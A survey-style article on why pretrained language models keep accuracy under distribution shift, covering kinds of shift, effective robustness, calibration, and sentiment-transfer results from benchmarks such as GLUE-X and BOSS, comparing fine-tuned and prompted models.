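# Out-of-distribution generalisation of large pretrained language models and its explanations

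## What "out-of-distribution" means for a pretrained model

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep doing a task on data from a different source than the examples it learned from. A classifier that learned to separate praise from complaint in Amazon product reviews may later be used on tweets, where the length, spelling and much of the vocabulary differ, and its accuracy usually falls. Pretrained language models, which first train on a very large body of general text, often lose less accuracy, and there are competing explanations of why. This is hard to explain partly because it is unclear what counts as out-of-distribution for such a model. Much of the general text came from the web, where reviews and social-media posts are plentiful, so the model may already have seen both kinds of writing.

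### From pretraining to a task

Pretraining means training a model to predict words in a very large body of text before giving it any particular task. Nobody has to label the text, because the missing word is the right answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes how, because of pretraining, developers now mostly adapt one model instead of training a separate system from scratch for each task on a large labelled dataset. Given some text, a pretrained model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

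Suppose a developer wants a pretrained model to label this film review positive or negative: "The plot is thin and the ending drags, but I would happily sit through it again." The developer can adapt the model to this task in several ways.

Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the task, here reviews with their correct labels. *BERT* (2018), the paper on an early pretrained model of that name, describes starting from the pretrained weights and updating all of them on the labelled data, which produces a separate model for each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

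In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The developer writes a handful of labelled reviews into the prompt, adds the new review and the word "Sentiment:", and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, because that many fitted into its input. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only an instruction and the new review.

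Brown and colleagues already expected the choice to matter outside the training distribution. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can exploit spurious features, which are cues whose link to the label holds in some domains but changes or reverses in others. If most of the labelled reviews that mention a certain director are favourable, the fine-tuned model may treat the name as praise. Zero-shot use avoids the quirks of a labelled dataset, but not those found throughout the pretraining text.

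### Three ways for the data to change

A dataset of texts $x$ with labels $y$ is a sample from a joint distribution $p(x,y)$. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the out-of-distribution setting as one where the training and test distributions differ. Since $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, they can differ in the texts, in the relation between text and label, or in both.

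A change in $p(x)$ alone is called covariate shift. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two film-review datasets, SST, with text from experts, and IMDb, with long reviews by ordinary viewers. The writing differs, but what counts as a favourable opinion does not. Most research concerns this kind of shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classified 619 experiments from 449 papers, and the large majority tested it.

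The label frequencies $p(y)$ can also change, and this alone can make a model's probabilities wrong. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, while 80% of a shop's reviews are positive. In both, the word "fine" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. A review containing "fine" is positive with probability 0.15/(0.15 + 0.10), or 60%, in the training set, but 0.24/(0.24 + 0.04), or about 86%, in the shop. A model that learned the first figure is therefore underconfident on the shop's reviews, even though the word is used the same way in both.

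In concept shift, the relation $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "It doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but a compliment to mascara. No classifier given only the sentence can be right about both. Adding a tag for the product category to each text removes the contradiction, and a prompt can include the tag without retraining. The relation can also change over time. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions the case of a word that once marked a bad review and later becomes slang for something good. Hupkes and colleagues call this kind of change "label shift", while Li and colleagues use "label distribution shift" for a change in label frequencies.

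Moving from one real dataset to another usually involves some of each.

### Out of which distribution?

If a model is fine-tuned on Amazon reviews and tested on tweets, the tweets are unlike its fine-tuning data but may be quite ordinary relative to its pretraining data. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the term separately for each training stage. Each stage $k$ has its own distribution $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$, and an input $x$ is out-of-distribution for that stage if it is unlikely under that distribution, for instance if $p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x)$ lies below some threshold $\tau_k$. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format that is familiar from pretraining but unlikely in the later stage that trains the model to follow instructions. If the model fails on it, the model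 has failed to follow the instruction, and more knowledge of code would not help.

The definition is sound but hard to apply to pretraining, because developers often keep the pretraining text secret or describe it only in outline. Many researchers therefore assume that their test data are new to the model. Hupkes and colleagues call this an "assumed shift" and found that it made up a growing share of the literature. They suggest this was probably because pretraining datasets had become so large and were so often private. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust only because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. In the extreme case, called contamination, the pretraining data contain the test items themselves.

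One remedy is to control the pretraining data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. The model has seen essentially no typos in training, so putting one typo into each of a chosen share of the words produces text that is out-of-distribution for it. The model takes single characters as input, which avoids the complication that a misspelt word might split into different tokens. This is about as clean as such a test gets, but the model is very different from one trained on the web.

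For large models, it is practical to name a reference dataset and call everything else out-of-distribution relative to it. The BOSS benchmark suite, described in *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), uses Amazon reviews as the reference for sentiment analysis. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) uses SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and counts 15 other question-answering datasets as out-of-distribution. It applies the same labels to zero-shot models, which were never trained on SQuAD's examples, so for these models "in-distribution" refers only to the reference dataset and not to their training data.

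### The generalisation gap and effective robustness

The simplest measure is the generalisation gap, in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy. It has two weaknesses.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, point out that a model may score lower on a new domain just because that domain is harder. In their hypothetical example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. If a model trained on B would score only 80 on B, then 10 of the 15 points lost on B come from its difficulty and 5 from the change of domain. If a model trained on C would score 70 on C, the model trained on A does better on C than the one trained there. Across more than 14,000 domain shifts, with sentiment analysis among the tasks, they found that a harder target domain often explained a large drop. Correcting for difficulty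 requires labelled training data from the target domain, which is often unavailable.

The gap also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted 78 standard image classifiers by their accuracy on the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on a newly collected version of that test set. Every model did worse on the new photographs, and the first accuracy predicted the second almost perfectly. So they proposed to measure only what a model achieves beyond that prediction. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

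$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)), \qquad \mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b,$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and $w$ and $b$ come from fitting a straight line to the baseline models. A model on the line has $\rho = 0$.

For example, suppose the fitted line has $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 2$, so the shift halves a baseline model's odds of being right. If the model's in-distribution accuracy is 80%, its odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the line predicts 66.7% accuracy under the shift. If it is 90%, the odds fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, and the line predicts 81.8%.

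| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Gap | Line's prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80.0% | 71.0% | 9.0 | 66.7% | +4.3 |
| Model B | 90.0% | 82.0% | 8.0 | 81.8% | +0.2 |

Model B is more robust when measured by the gap, but A is more robust when measured by effective robustness, because B does no better out of distribution than an ordinary model with the same in-distribution accuracy. Someone who needs tweets labelled should still pick B, which gets 82 in 100 right, compared with 71 for A. Taori and colleagues advise also reporting whether an intervention raises out-of-distribution accuracy, because a method can increase $\rho$ while making a model worse everywhere.

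All of this assumes that models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies fall close to a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and found very tight lines for many pairs of datasets, with $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, often above 0.99. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the line but hardly ever off it, while pretraining on other data sometimes did move them off it. The pattern also has exceptions. On images of tumour tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can make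 the correlation negative.

The choice of reference dataset matters most for pretrained models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned photographs. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the order reversed when YFCC was the reference. A model that never trained on the reference dataset scores lower on it, so the fitted line predicts lower accuracy for that model on shifted data, and the model exceeds the prediction more easily. Fitting a plane to accuracies on two reference datasets removed much of this effect. In a related comparison on a shifted version of the image dataset CIFAR-10, models trained on ImageNet had an effective robustness of 3.9 points with CIFAR-10 as the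 only reference and 0.6 when ImageNet was added. Similarly, when a prompted language model lies above a line fitted to fine-tuned models, part of the gap may arise because the prompted model never trained on the reference dataset.

### Calibration and cross-entropy loss

Accuracy ignores how sure a model is. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To measure departures from this, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare, within each bin $B_m$, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of the differences:

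$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For example, 100 reviews might be divided into three bins by the model's confidence. The lowest bin has 20 reviews with average confidence 0.60, of which the model labels 13 correctly, an accuracy of 0.65. The middle bin has 30 reviews with average confidence 0.75 and 21 correct (0.70), and the top bin has 50 reviews with average confidence 0.94 and 42 correct (0.84). The calibration error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075. Average confidence over all 100 reviews exceeds accuracy by only 0.055, because underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets some of the overconfidence in the other two. Errors on different kinds of text can also offset one another. A model that gives every label 80% confidence, and is right on 90% of film reviews and 70% of tweets, is perfectly calibrated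 on an equal mixture of the two, but underconfident on the reviews and overconfident on the tweets. Multi-domain calibration therefore requires confidence to match accuracy within each domain separately. Even a well-calibrated model may not be useful. On a balanced dataset, a model that labels every example positive with 50% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

Pretraining bears on calibration through the quantity that it minimises. The cross-entropy loss over a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$ is

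$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

the average negative log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the token that actually comes next. A token that received probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, one that received 0.05 adds 3.0. In expectation only the true conditional probabilities minimise this loss, and true probabilities are calibrated. Real training stops short of that ideal, and Guo and colleagues found the deep image classifiers of 2017 markedly overconfident although their training used the same kind of loss.

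Language models seem to be better calibrated before instruction tuning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) suggest why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model were 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%, lowering its confidence on them would reduce the loss, so training should make that easy correction. In their experiments, pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered questions directly, but instruction-tuned versions were not reliably so.

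### Three explanations

The accounts of why pretrained models transfer are compatible with one another, but they do predict different things.

The coverage explanation is that the pretraining data already contained plenty of text like the test material. If so, replacing all tweets in the pretraining data with an equal amount of other text, while keeping the model the same size, should lower accuracy on tweets in particular.

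According to the scale explanation, more parameters, more training tokens and more computation produce internal features that carry over from one kind of text to another. If this is right, larger models trained on the same mixture of text should keep more of their accuracy on kinds of text that the mixture lacks.

According to the calibration explanation, a model that is well calibrated in each of many text domains cannot rely much on a cue that works in only one of them, because the cue would make the model overconfident in domains where it fails. If so, then of two models with the same size and pretraining data, the one with lower calibration error within each domain should transfer better to a new domain.

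## How well sentiment classification transfers between kinds of text

The three explanations all assume that pretrained language models transfer well. In sentiment analysis, how well they transfer depends heavily on the datasets. A pretrained model fine-tuned on one set of English reviews and tested on another typically loses zero to five points of accuracy, often less than older models lose. When the model is fine-tuned on Amazon reviews and tested on tweets, the loss can reach 40 points, although the make-up of the test sets probably accounts for part of it.

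### Pretrained models compared with older ones

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested thirteen models on seven datasets. Four of the datasets concern sentiment: SST-2 (short film reviews by experts), IMDb (longer film reviews by viewers), Yelp restaurant reviews and Amazon product reviews. To create a distribution shift, they paired two datasets, such as SST-2 and IMDb, or split one dataset by its metadata, such as a restaurant's cuisine. They trained each model on one source, then tested it on new texts from that source and from another.

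The simplest model, a bag-of-words classifier, classifies a text by which words occur in it, regardless of their order. Six others use word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of single words, from one of two existing collections, word2vec and GloVe. These models combine the vectors in a sentence by averaging them, processing them in order with a network called an LSTM, or applying a convolutional network (ConvNet) to short runs of neighbouring words. The word vectors were learned from outside text, but the network that combines them is trained only on the labelled examples. Five models are pretrained Transformers, the kind of network used in current language models: BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with more pretraining data), ALBERT, and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT.

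The table gives accuracies in per cent for most of the models on the two film-review datasets. The gaps come from unrounded accuracies.

| Model | Trained on SST-2: SST-2 | IMDb | Gap | Trained on IMDb: IMDb | SST-2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 6.8 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 7.6 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 | 9.5 | 89.9 | 63.7 | 26.3 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 | 5.3 | 91.3 | 79.9 | 11.4 |
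| ConvNet, word2vec | 85.3 | 81.0 | 4.4 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 8.0 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 84.8 | 81.0 | 3.8 | 91.0 | 80.0 | 10.9 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 4.4 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 4.3 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 4.3 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 2.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 3.4 |

The effect is clearest for the models trained on IMDb. On IMDb, both ConvNets and the LSTM with GloVe vectors score within a point of BERT Base. On SST-2, they score between 79.9% and 83.0%, while BERT Base scores 87.6%. Because the models score almost the same on IMDb, BERT's lead on SST-2 cannot come from being a better classifier in general. Effective robustness is meant to capture this kind of advantage.

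In the other direction, from SST-2 to IMDb, the evidence is weaker. BERT Base loses as many points of accuracy as one of the ConvNets and more than the other, and BERT Large loses even more. Only RoBERTa loses fewer points than every older model. All the pretrained models are more accurate than the older ones on IMDb, but they were already more accurate on SST-2.

The models differ little in how well they transfer between kinds of Yelp review. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on reviews of American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese restaurants and tested on the other three cuisines. Averaged over the twelve pairs of training and test cuisines, RoBERTa lost 0.9 points, BERT Base 0.8, the ConvNet with GloVe vectors 0.7 and the bag-of-words model 2.5. People presumably praise a ramen bar and a pizzeria in much the same words, so a model needs no special ability to transfer from one to the other.

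BERT Base was fine-tuned to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, using 50,000 reviews from one product category at a time. It transferred well between men's, women's and baby clothing, but its accuracy fell sharply when it was trained on baby clothing and tested on music. Both sets of reviews come from the same website and use the same rating scale, so a change of topic can be enough to cause a large drop.

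On other tasks, the contrast between old and new models was sometimes much greater. An LSTM trained to judge the similarity of image captions reached a correlation with human judgements of 75.7 (out of 100) on image captions and 38.3 on video captions, while RoBERTa scored 94.2 and 94.3. But RoBERTa did not transfer well everywhere, and its score fell by 15.8 points between news headlines and another set of news sentences. In a reading task, BERT Base did better on CNN articles than on Daily Mail articles whichever of the two it was trained on, so that gap mostly reflects the difficulty of the test, a problem Calderon and colleagues later warned about.

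### What distinguished the more robust models

Hendrycks and colleagues compared different sizes of BERT and of ALBERT and found that, unlike in image classification, larger models did not have smaller gaps. They also found that distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, can reduce robustness. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points between CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 6.6 for BERT Base. On Yelp, however, DistilBERT transferred about as well as the others.

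Their evidence that diverse pretraining data improves robustness comes from comparing RoBERTa with BERT Large. RoBERTa was more robust, and one of the largest differences between the two is that RoBERTa was trained on more text. This evidence is suggestive at best, because RoBERTa's developers also changed the training procedure, and the comparison does not separate the effect of more text from that of more varied text.

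Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that the quantity of pretraining text cannot explain why BERT transfers better than GloVe, since the GloVe vectors come from about 840 billion tokens and BERT's pretraining used about 3 billion. GloVe gives each word a single vector, so "not" and "good" have the same vectors in "not good" as anywhere else, and the network on top has to learn from the labelled reviews how words combine. BERT learns this during pretraining. Seeing a lot of text is therefore not sufficient for good transfer. The coverage explanation is still possible, because a model might need to have seen the right kinds of text as well as being able to learn from whole sentences. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that the self-supervised training task might also be part of the answer.

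They also checked whether a sentiment classifier becomes less confident on text that is not a review, such as a newsgroup post. They set a confidence threshold that would flag 95% of these texts, then counted how many SST-2 sentences it flagged by mistake. Averaged over five non-review datasets, the false-alarm rate was 88% for the bag-of-words model, 33% for BERT Base and 43% for RoBERTa. On a second measure, which considers all thresholds, BERT Base and RoBERTa were about level. RoBERTa transferred best but was not clearly the best at lowering its confidence on unfamiliar text, which complicates any simple link between transfer and calibration.

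### More review datasets and a human baseline

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of the same kind in *GLUE-X*. They fine-tuned 19 pretrained models on SST-2 and tested them on almost five million reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian online shop Flipkart. The best model, ELECTRA-large, scored 97.3% on SST-2 and an average of 94.7% on the four other datasets. RoBERTa-large fell from 95.9% to 93.1%, and BERT-base from 92.9% to 89.4%. The smallest version of GPT-2 fell the most, from 90.9% to 82.5%.

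Yang and colleagues also hired annotators to label 1,000 reviews from each of the other datasets, after showing them instructions and a few examples from SST-2. The annotators agreed with the official labels 92.4% of the time, less often than ELECTRA-large did, so there was little left to gain on these datasets. This does not show that the model understands reviews better than people do, because the official label usually comes from the reviewer's star rating, and a reader may reasonably find a four-star review lukewarm.

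Sentiment classification is a favourable case for transfer. Across all eight tasks in the benchmark, ELECTRA-large averaged 89.2 on the original test sets and 74.6 on the shifted ones, where the annotators scored 80.1. Results were worst for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. ELECTRA-large fell from 74.3 to 37.9 on that task, where guessing scores zero. An explanation that fits the sentiment results may not apply to such tasks.

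The sentiment results on model size differ from those of Hendrycks and colleagues. BERT-large had a smaller gap than BERT-base (2.0 points against 3.5). GPT-2's gap shrank from 8.5 points in the small version to 2.9 in the medium version, but did not shrink further in the large version. The gap for Google's T5 was 2.6 points with 61 million parameters, 1.0 with 223 million and 1.6 with 738 million. Yang and colleagues concluded from all eight tasks that the type of model mattered more than the number of parameters.

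They also examined which words the sentiment predictions depended on by masking short phrases and recording how much the model's output changed. They then compared the influential words with those that annotators had marked as reasons for the label. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 11.5 for RoBERTa-large, the lowest of all the models, and 20.5 for ELECTRA-small, the highest. RoBERTa-large nevertheless transferred better, scoring 93.1% on the shifted reviews against 89.4% for ELECTRA-small. A model can evidently transfer well between review sites without relying on the words that people would pick. Perhaps it uses cues that people overlook but that hold on all these sites, or perhaps masking is a poor way to measure what a model relies on.

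Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with one labelled SST-2 example per class. On samples of 1,000 texts, it scored 95.8% on SST-2 and 95.9% on the other reviews. They cautioned that the test datasets might have been in GPT-3.5's training data.

### Looking for harder shifts

Models lose so little accuracy between review sites that such tests reveal little about which models are robust. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this criticism of the field as a whole in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. Of the nine earlier sentiment studies they surveyed, only three included tweets. The other six tested transfer between reviews of films, restaurants and products, which are similar enough that a model can do well without much ability to generalise.

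Their alternative is BOSS, a suite of 20 datasets for five tasks. For each task, they chose a large and varied reference dataset so that a model could learn the task properly. They then looked for test datasets that differed from the reference in meaning, measured by comparing numerical representations of the texts, and on which a model fine-tuned on the reference lost a lot of accuracy. For sentiment, the reference is a mixture of Amazon reviews from 29 product categories. They considered IMDb, Yelp and a second collection of Amazon reviews as test datasets but did not select them. The three test datasets are SemEval, which consists of tweets; SST, here with three labels instead of two; and DynaSent, a collection of sentences that earlier sentiment models tended to get wrong.

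Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned models of varying strength and plotted accuracy on the reference against accuracy on each test dataset. They found three typical shapes:

- **A straight line.** Accuracy on both datasets rises together. This is the pattern for sentiment.
- **A line with a bend.** Accuracy on the test dataset rises slowly at first, then quickly once accuracy on the reference passes a certain point. They suggest that models first learn spurious features, which help only on the reference, and later learn more of the task itself.
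- **A V.** Accuracy on the test dataset falls before it rises. This occurred mainly in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model of middling ability may learn to check whether the two sentences share words, which works on the reference and misleads it elsewhere, while a stronger model can ignore that cue.

One pair of datasets for detecting toxic comments fitted none of these. The test comments contained typos and distracting sentences meant to fool a classifier, and models that did better on ordinary comments did worse on them.

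The straight line for sentiment means that improving a fine-tuned model on Amazon reviews also improves it on tweets, but the model may still never do well on tweets. Yuan and colleagues tried five methods designed to increase robustness, including adding altered copies of the training texts and training on slightly perturbed inputs. Four of them changed accuracy on the three test datasets by less than four points in either direction. The fifth, which combines models to discourage reliance on known biases, raised accuracy by five points on tweets but lowered it by 40 on Amazon reviews.

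### Fine-tuned and prompted models on BOSS

The following accuracies for fine-tuned models and large prompted ones are from the first version of the BOSS paper (June 2023).

| Model | Use | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval tweets | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, under 1 billion parameters | Fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.94 | 47.38 | 49.90 | 75.16 |
| T5-3B | Fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.63 | 51.11 | 50.93 | 74.13 |
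| T5-3B | Zero-shot | 84.55 | 33.63 | 34.27 | 37.68 |
| T0-3B | Zero-shot | 88.33 | 43.80 | 41.08 | 58.76 |
| LLaMA-7B | Zero-shot | 75.66 | 54.05 | 37.60 | 46.43 |
| text-davinci-003 | Zero-shot | 82.92 | 70.09 | 66.86 | 77.13 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Zero-shot | 85.63 | 74.46 | 68.33 | 77.04 |

The smaller fine-tuned T5 beats gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, by five points on Amazon reviews, but trails it by 27 points on DynaSent, 18 on tweets and 2 on SST. Yuan and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a small model when there is plenty of labelled data from the right domain, and prompting a large model otherwise. This advice is sensible, but the comparison has several problems as a measurement of how much better large models generalise.

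The datasets also differ in how often each label occurs. To obtain three classes, Yuan and colleagues kept the Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars. They describe balancing the classes in the training set but do not mention doing so in the test set, and most Amazon reviews are favourable. Without examples in the prompt, T5-3B scored 84.55% on Amazon and between 33% and 38% on the other three datasets. Adding labelled examples left all four scores exactly the same. A model that labelled every text "positive" would produce this pattern if about 85% of the Amazon test reviews and roughly a third of the other texts were positive.

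If that is right, 90.94% on Amazon is much less impressive than it looks, and the fall to 49.90% on tweets is partly an effect of the label frequencies. A fairer measure is the share of the constant answer's errors that a model avoids. On Amazon the constant answer is wrong 15.45% of the time and the smaller fine-tuned T5 9.06%, so T5 avoids 41% of the errors. It avoids 60% on SST, 24% on tweets and 21% on DynaSent. The measure is rough, but it suggests that T5 transfers well from Amazon to SST and poorly to tweets and DynaSent, even after allowing for label frequencies. For gpt-3.5-turbo the shares are 7% on Amazon, 63% on SST, 52% on tweets and 62% on DynaSent.

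The label "neutral" also means different things in reviews and tweets. A three-star review usually mixes praise and complaint or expresses mild disappointment, while a neutral tweet may just announce the date of a concert. A model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews learns only the first meaning, whereas a prompted model can use the ordinary sense of the word. The change in meaning would be concept shift, and it would hurt the fine-tuned model even if it processed the language of tweets perfectly. It might also explain why the prompted model does relatively poorly on Amazon, where three stars is an unusual definition of neutral.

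The way BOSS selects its datasets also favours the prompted models. BOSS kept datasets on which a fine-tuned model did badly, and DynaSent's creators had already looked for sentences that such models misclassify. If two models both average 75% over ten candidate datasets but fail on different ones, the second will be far ahead on the datasets where the first scores below 60%, although neither is better overall. The selection is reasonable for a benchmark meant to be hard for fine-tuned models, but it makes the size of gpt-3.5-turbo's lead hard to interpret.

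Even so, gpt-3.5-turbo labels 68% of the tweets correctly, 18 points more than the fine-tuned model, so at least that much of the fine-tuned model's shortfall must come from something other than ambiguous tweets or careless labels.

The reason for gpt-3.5-turbo's advantage is harder to identify, because the model differs from the small T5 in size, pretraining data and training to follow instructions, and it was not fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. The other rows of the table help a little. T5-3B scored four points higher than the smaller T5 on DynaSent and one point higher on tweets, but one point lower on SST, so more parameters alone did little for a fine-tuned model. T0-3B, a relative of T5-3B trained to follow instructions for many tasks, did worse than the fine-tuned T5-3B on all three test datasets. LLaMA-7B, which had no instruction training, beat it on DynaSent but fell far behind on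 tweets and SST. So neither zero-shot use nor instruction training was enough at these sizes. The large gains appear only in the two OpenAI models, which combine greater scale, instruction training and undisclosed data.

Labelled examples in the prompt changed gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy only slightly. On tweets, accuracy fell from 68.3% without examples to 65.3% with examples from Amazon reviews and 66.8% with examples from the tweet dataset. If the model's remaining errors on tweets came mainly from a mismatch with that dataset's labelling conventions, the tweet examples should have helped. On DynaSent, both kinds of examples raised accuracy by three to five points.

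Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the model's undisclosed training data may have included the test items. In their view, the only shift one can be sure of is a shift in time, so a proper test needs texts published after the training data was collected.

### Newer models and rewritten reviews

*aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing the safety and robustness of language models, uses unfamiliar text made by rewriting SST-2 sentences in ten ways. One version adds misspellings and another swaps in Shakespearean words. The other eight are automatic paraphrases in the style of the Bible, Romantic poetry, Shakespeare or Twitter, with a cautious and a more adventurous version of each style. The model must classify each rewritten sentence as positive or negative, and its answer counts as correct if it matches the original sentence's label.

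The scores, published in April 2025, were 88.9% for Grok 3, 88.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 87.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 86.2% for DeepSeek Chat. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, scored 87.6%. These scores cover only rewritten sentences, so they do not measure a generalisation gap. On ordinary SST-2 sentences, the best fine-tuned model in *GLUE-X* reached 97.3% and GPT-3.5 reached 95.8%.

Some of the rewriting destroys the sentiment, so the difference in scores should not be read as a failure to cope with unusual styles. One original sentence praises a film as "a refreshingly serious look at young women". A Shakespearean version turns this into "a soberly sad look on young women", and one in the style of Romantic poetry breaks off after "the film's young ladies' view", without giving a verdict. A careful reader would often disagree with the official label too. An 8-billion-parameter model also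 scores as well as much larger ones, which suggests that all of them are close to the highest score the dataset allows. Human scores on the same rewritten sentences would show whether they are.

Some models did differ clearly on the platform's test. Versions of Qwen 2.5 trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost a good deal of robustness, especially the 7-billion-parameter one. This result resembles the earlier one for DistilBERT, although DistilBERT was distilled quite differently, by imitating BERT's general predictions rather than learning from worked-out answers.

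Unlike fine-tuned classifiers, prompted models are also exposed to shifts in the wording of their instructions. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) gave three open models SST-2 sentences with instructions that contained misspellings or substituted words. Accuracy averaged 70.7% for Llama 2 7B, 77.4% for Llama 2 13B and 80.2% for Mixtral 8x7B. The reviews came from an ordinary dataset, so in any zero-shot test that uses a single wording, sensitivity to the instruction can look like poor transfer. Yang, Tab and colleagues also use Flipkart reviews as out-of-distribution data and acknowledge that this is an assumed shift, of the kind Hupkes and colleagues described.

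By 2023, the gap had nearly closed for positive and negative reviews in English, though the prompted models may have seen the test data. The gap remained for tweets with a neutral class, where gpt-3.5-turbo still got almost a third wrong. The 2025 results cover only rewritten film reviews with two labels, so they do not show whether newer models have fixed this, and none of these measurements includes a model from 2026. Finding out would require testing current models on tweets written after their training data was collected, and having people label the same tweets to show how much of the remaining error is avoidable.

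## How fine-tuning and prompting keep or lose transfer

The fine-tuned T5 may trail gpt-3.5-turbo on tweets because it is the weaker model, or because fine-tuning on reviews reduced its ability to handle other text. Researchers can separate these explanations by adapting the same pretrained model, or at least similar ones, in different ways. This also helps show where transfer comes from, because a model that transfers well without labelled examples must have acquired the ability before adaptation.

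### Question answering with 350 models

Awadalla and colleagues tested over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. The passages in the other datasets come from sources such as the New York Times, Amazon reviews, medical articles and school textbooks. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

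Most of the models were fine-tuned on SQuAD. Standard fine-tuning adds a new layer, called a head, that marks where the answer begins and ends in the passage. Prompt fine-tuning adds no layer and trains the model to write out the answer as text. For in-context learning, the prompt included one or four SQuAD examples, while zero-shot prompts contained only the passage and the question. The prompted models included GPT-J and OPT, which had no instruction training, so the effect does not depend on instruction training.

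The fully fine-tuned models lay close to a single trend, in which models with higher SQuAD scores also had higher averages on the other 15 datasets. Neither architecture nor two training methods designed to increase robustness changed this trend. The zero-shot and in-context models lay well above it. Some of that advantage may come from using SQuAD as the only reference, the problem Shi and colleagues found with image models.

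The advantage was also relative, since the best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher than the best in-context model on SQuAD but about the same on the other datasets. Someone with questions about medical articles would therefore gain little by choosing the in-context model. The loss of the fine-tuned model's lead outside SQuAD suggests that part of what a model learns from fine-tuning is specific to SQuAD, such as its annotators' habits in choosing where an answer ends.

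That comparison also varies the pretrained model. A better-controlled one varies only the amount of fine-tuning. Awadalla and colleagues used prompt fine-tuning to train GPT models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples. With more examples, the models improved on SQuAD and their effective robustness fell, though they may still have improved on the other datasets.

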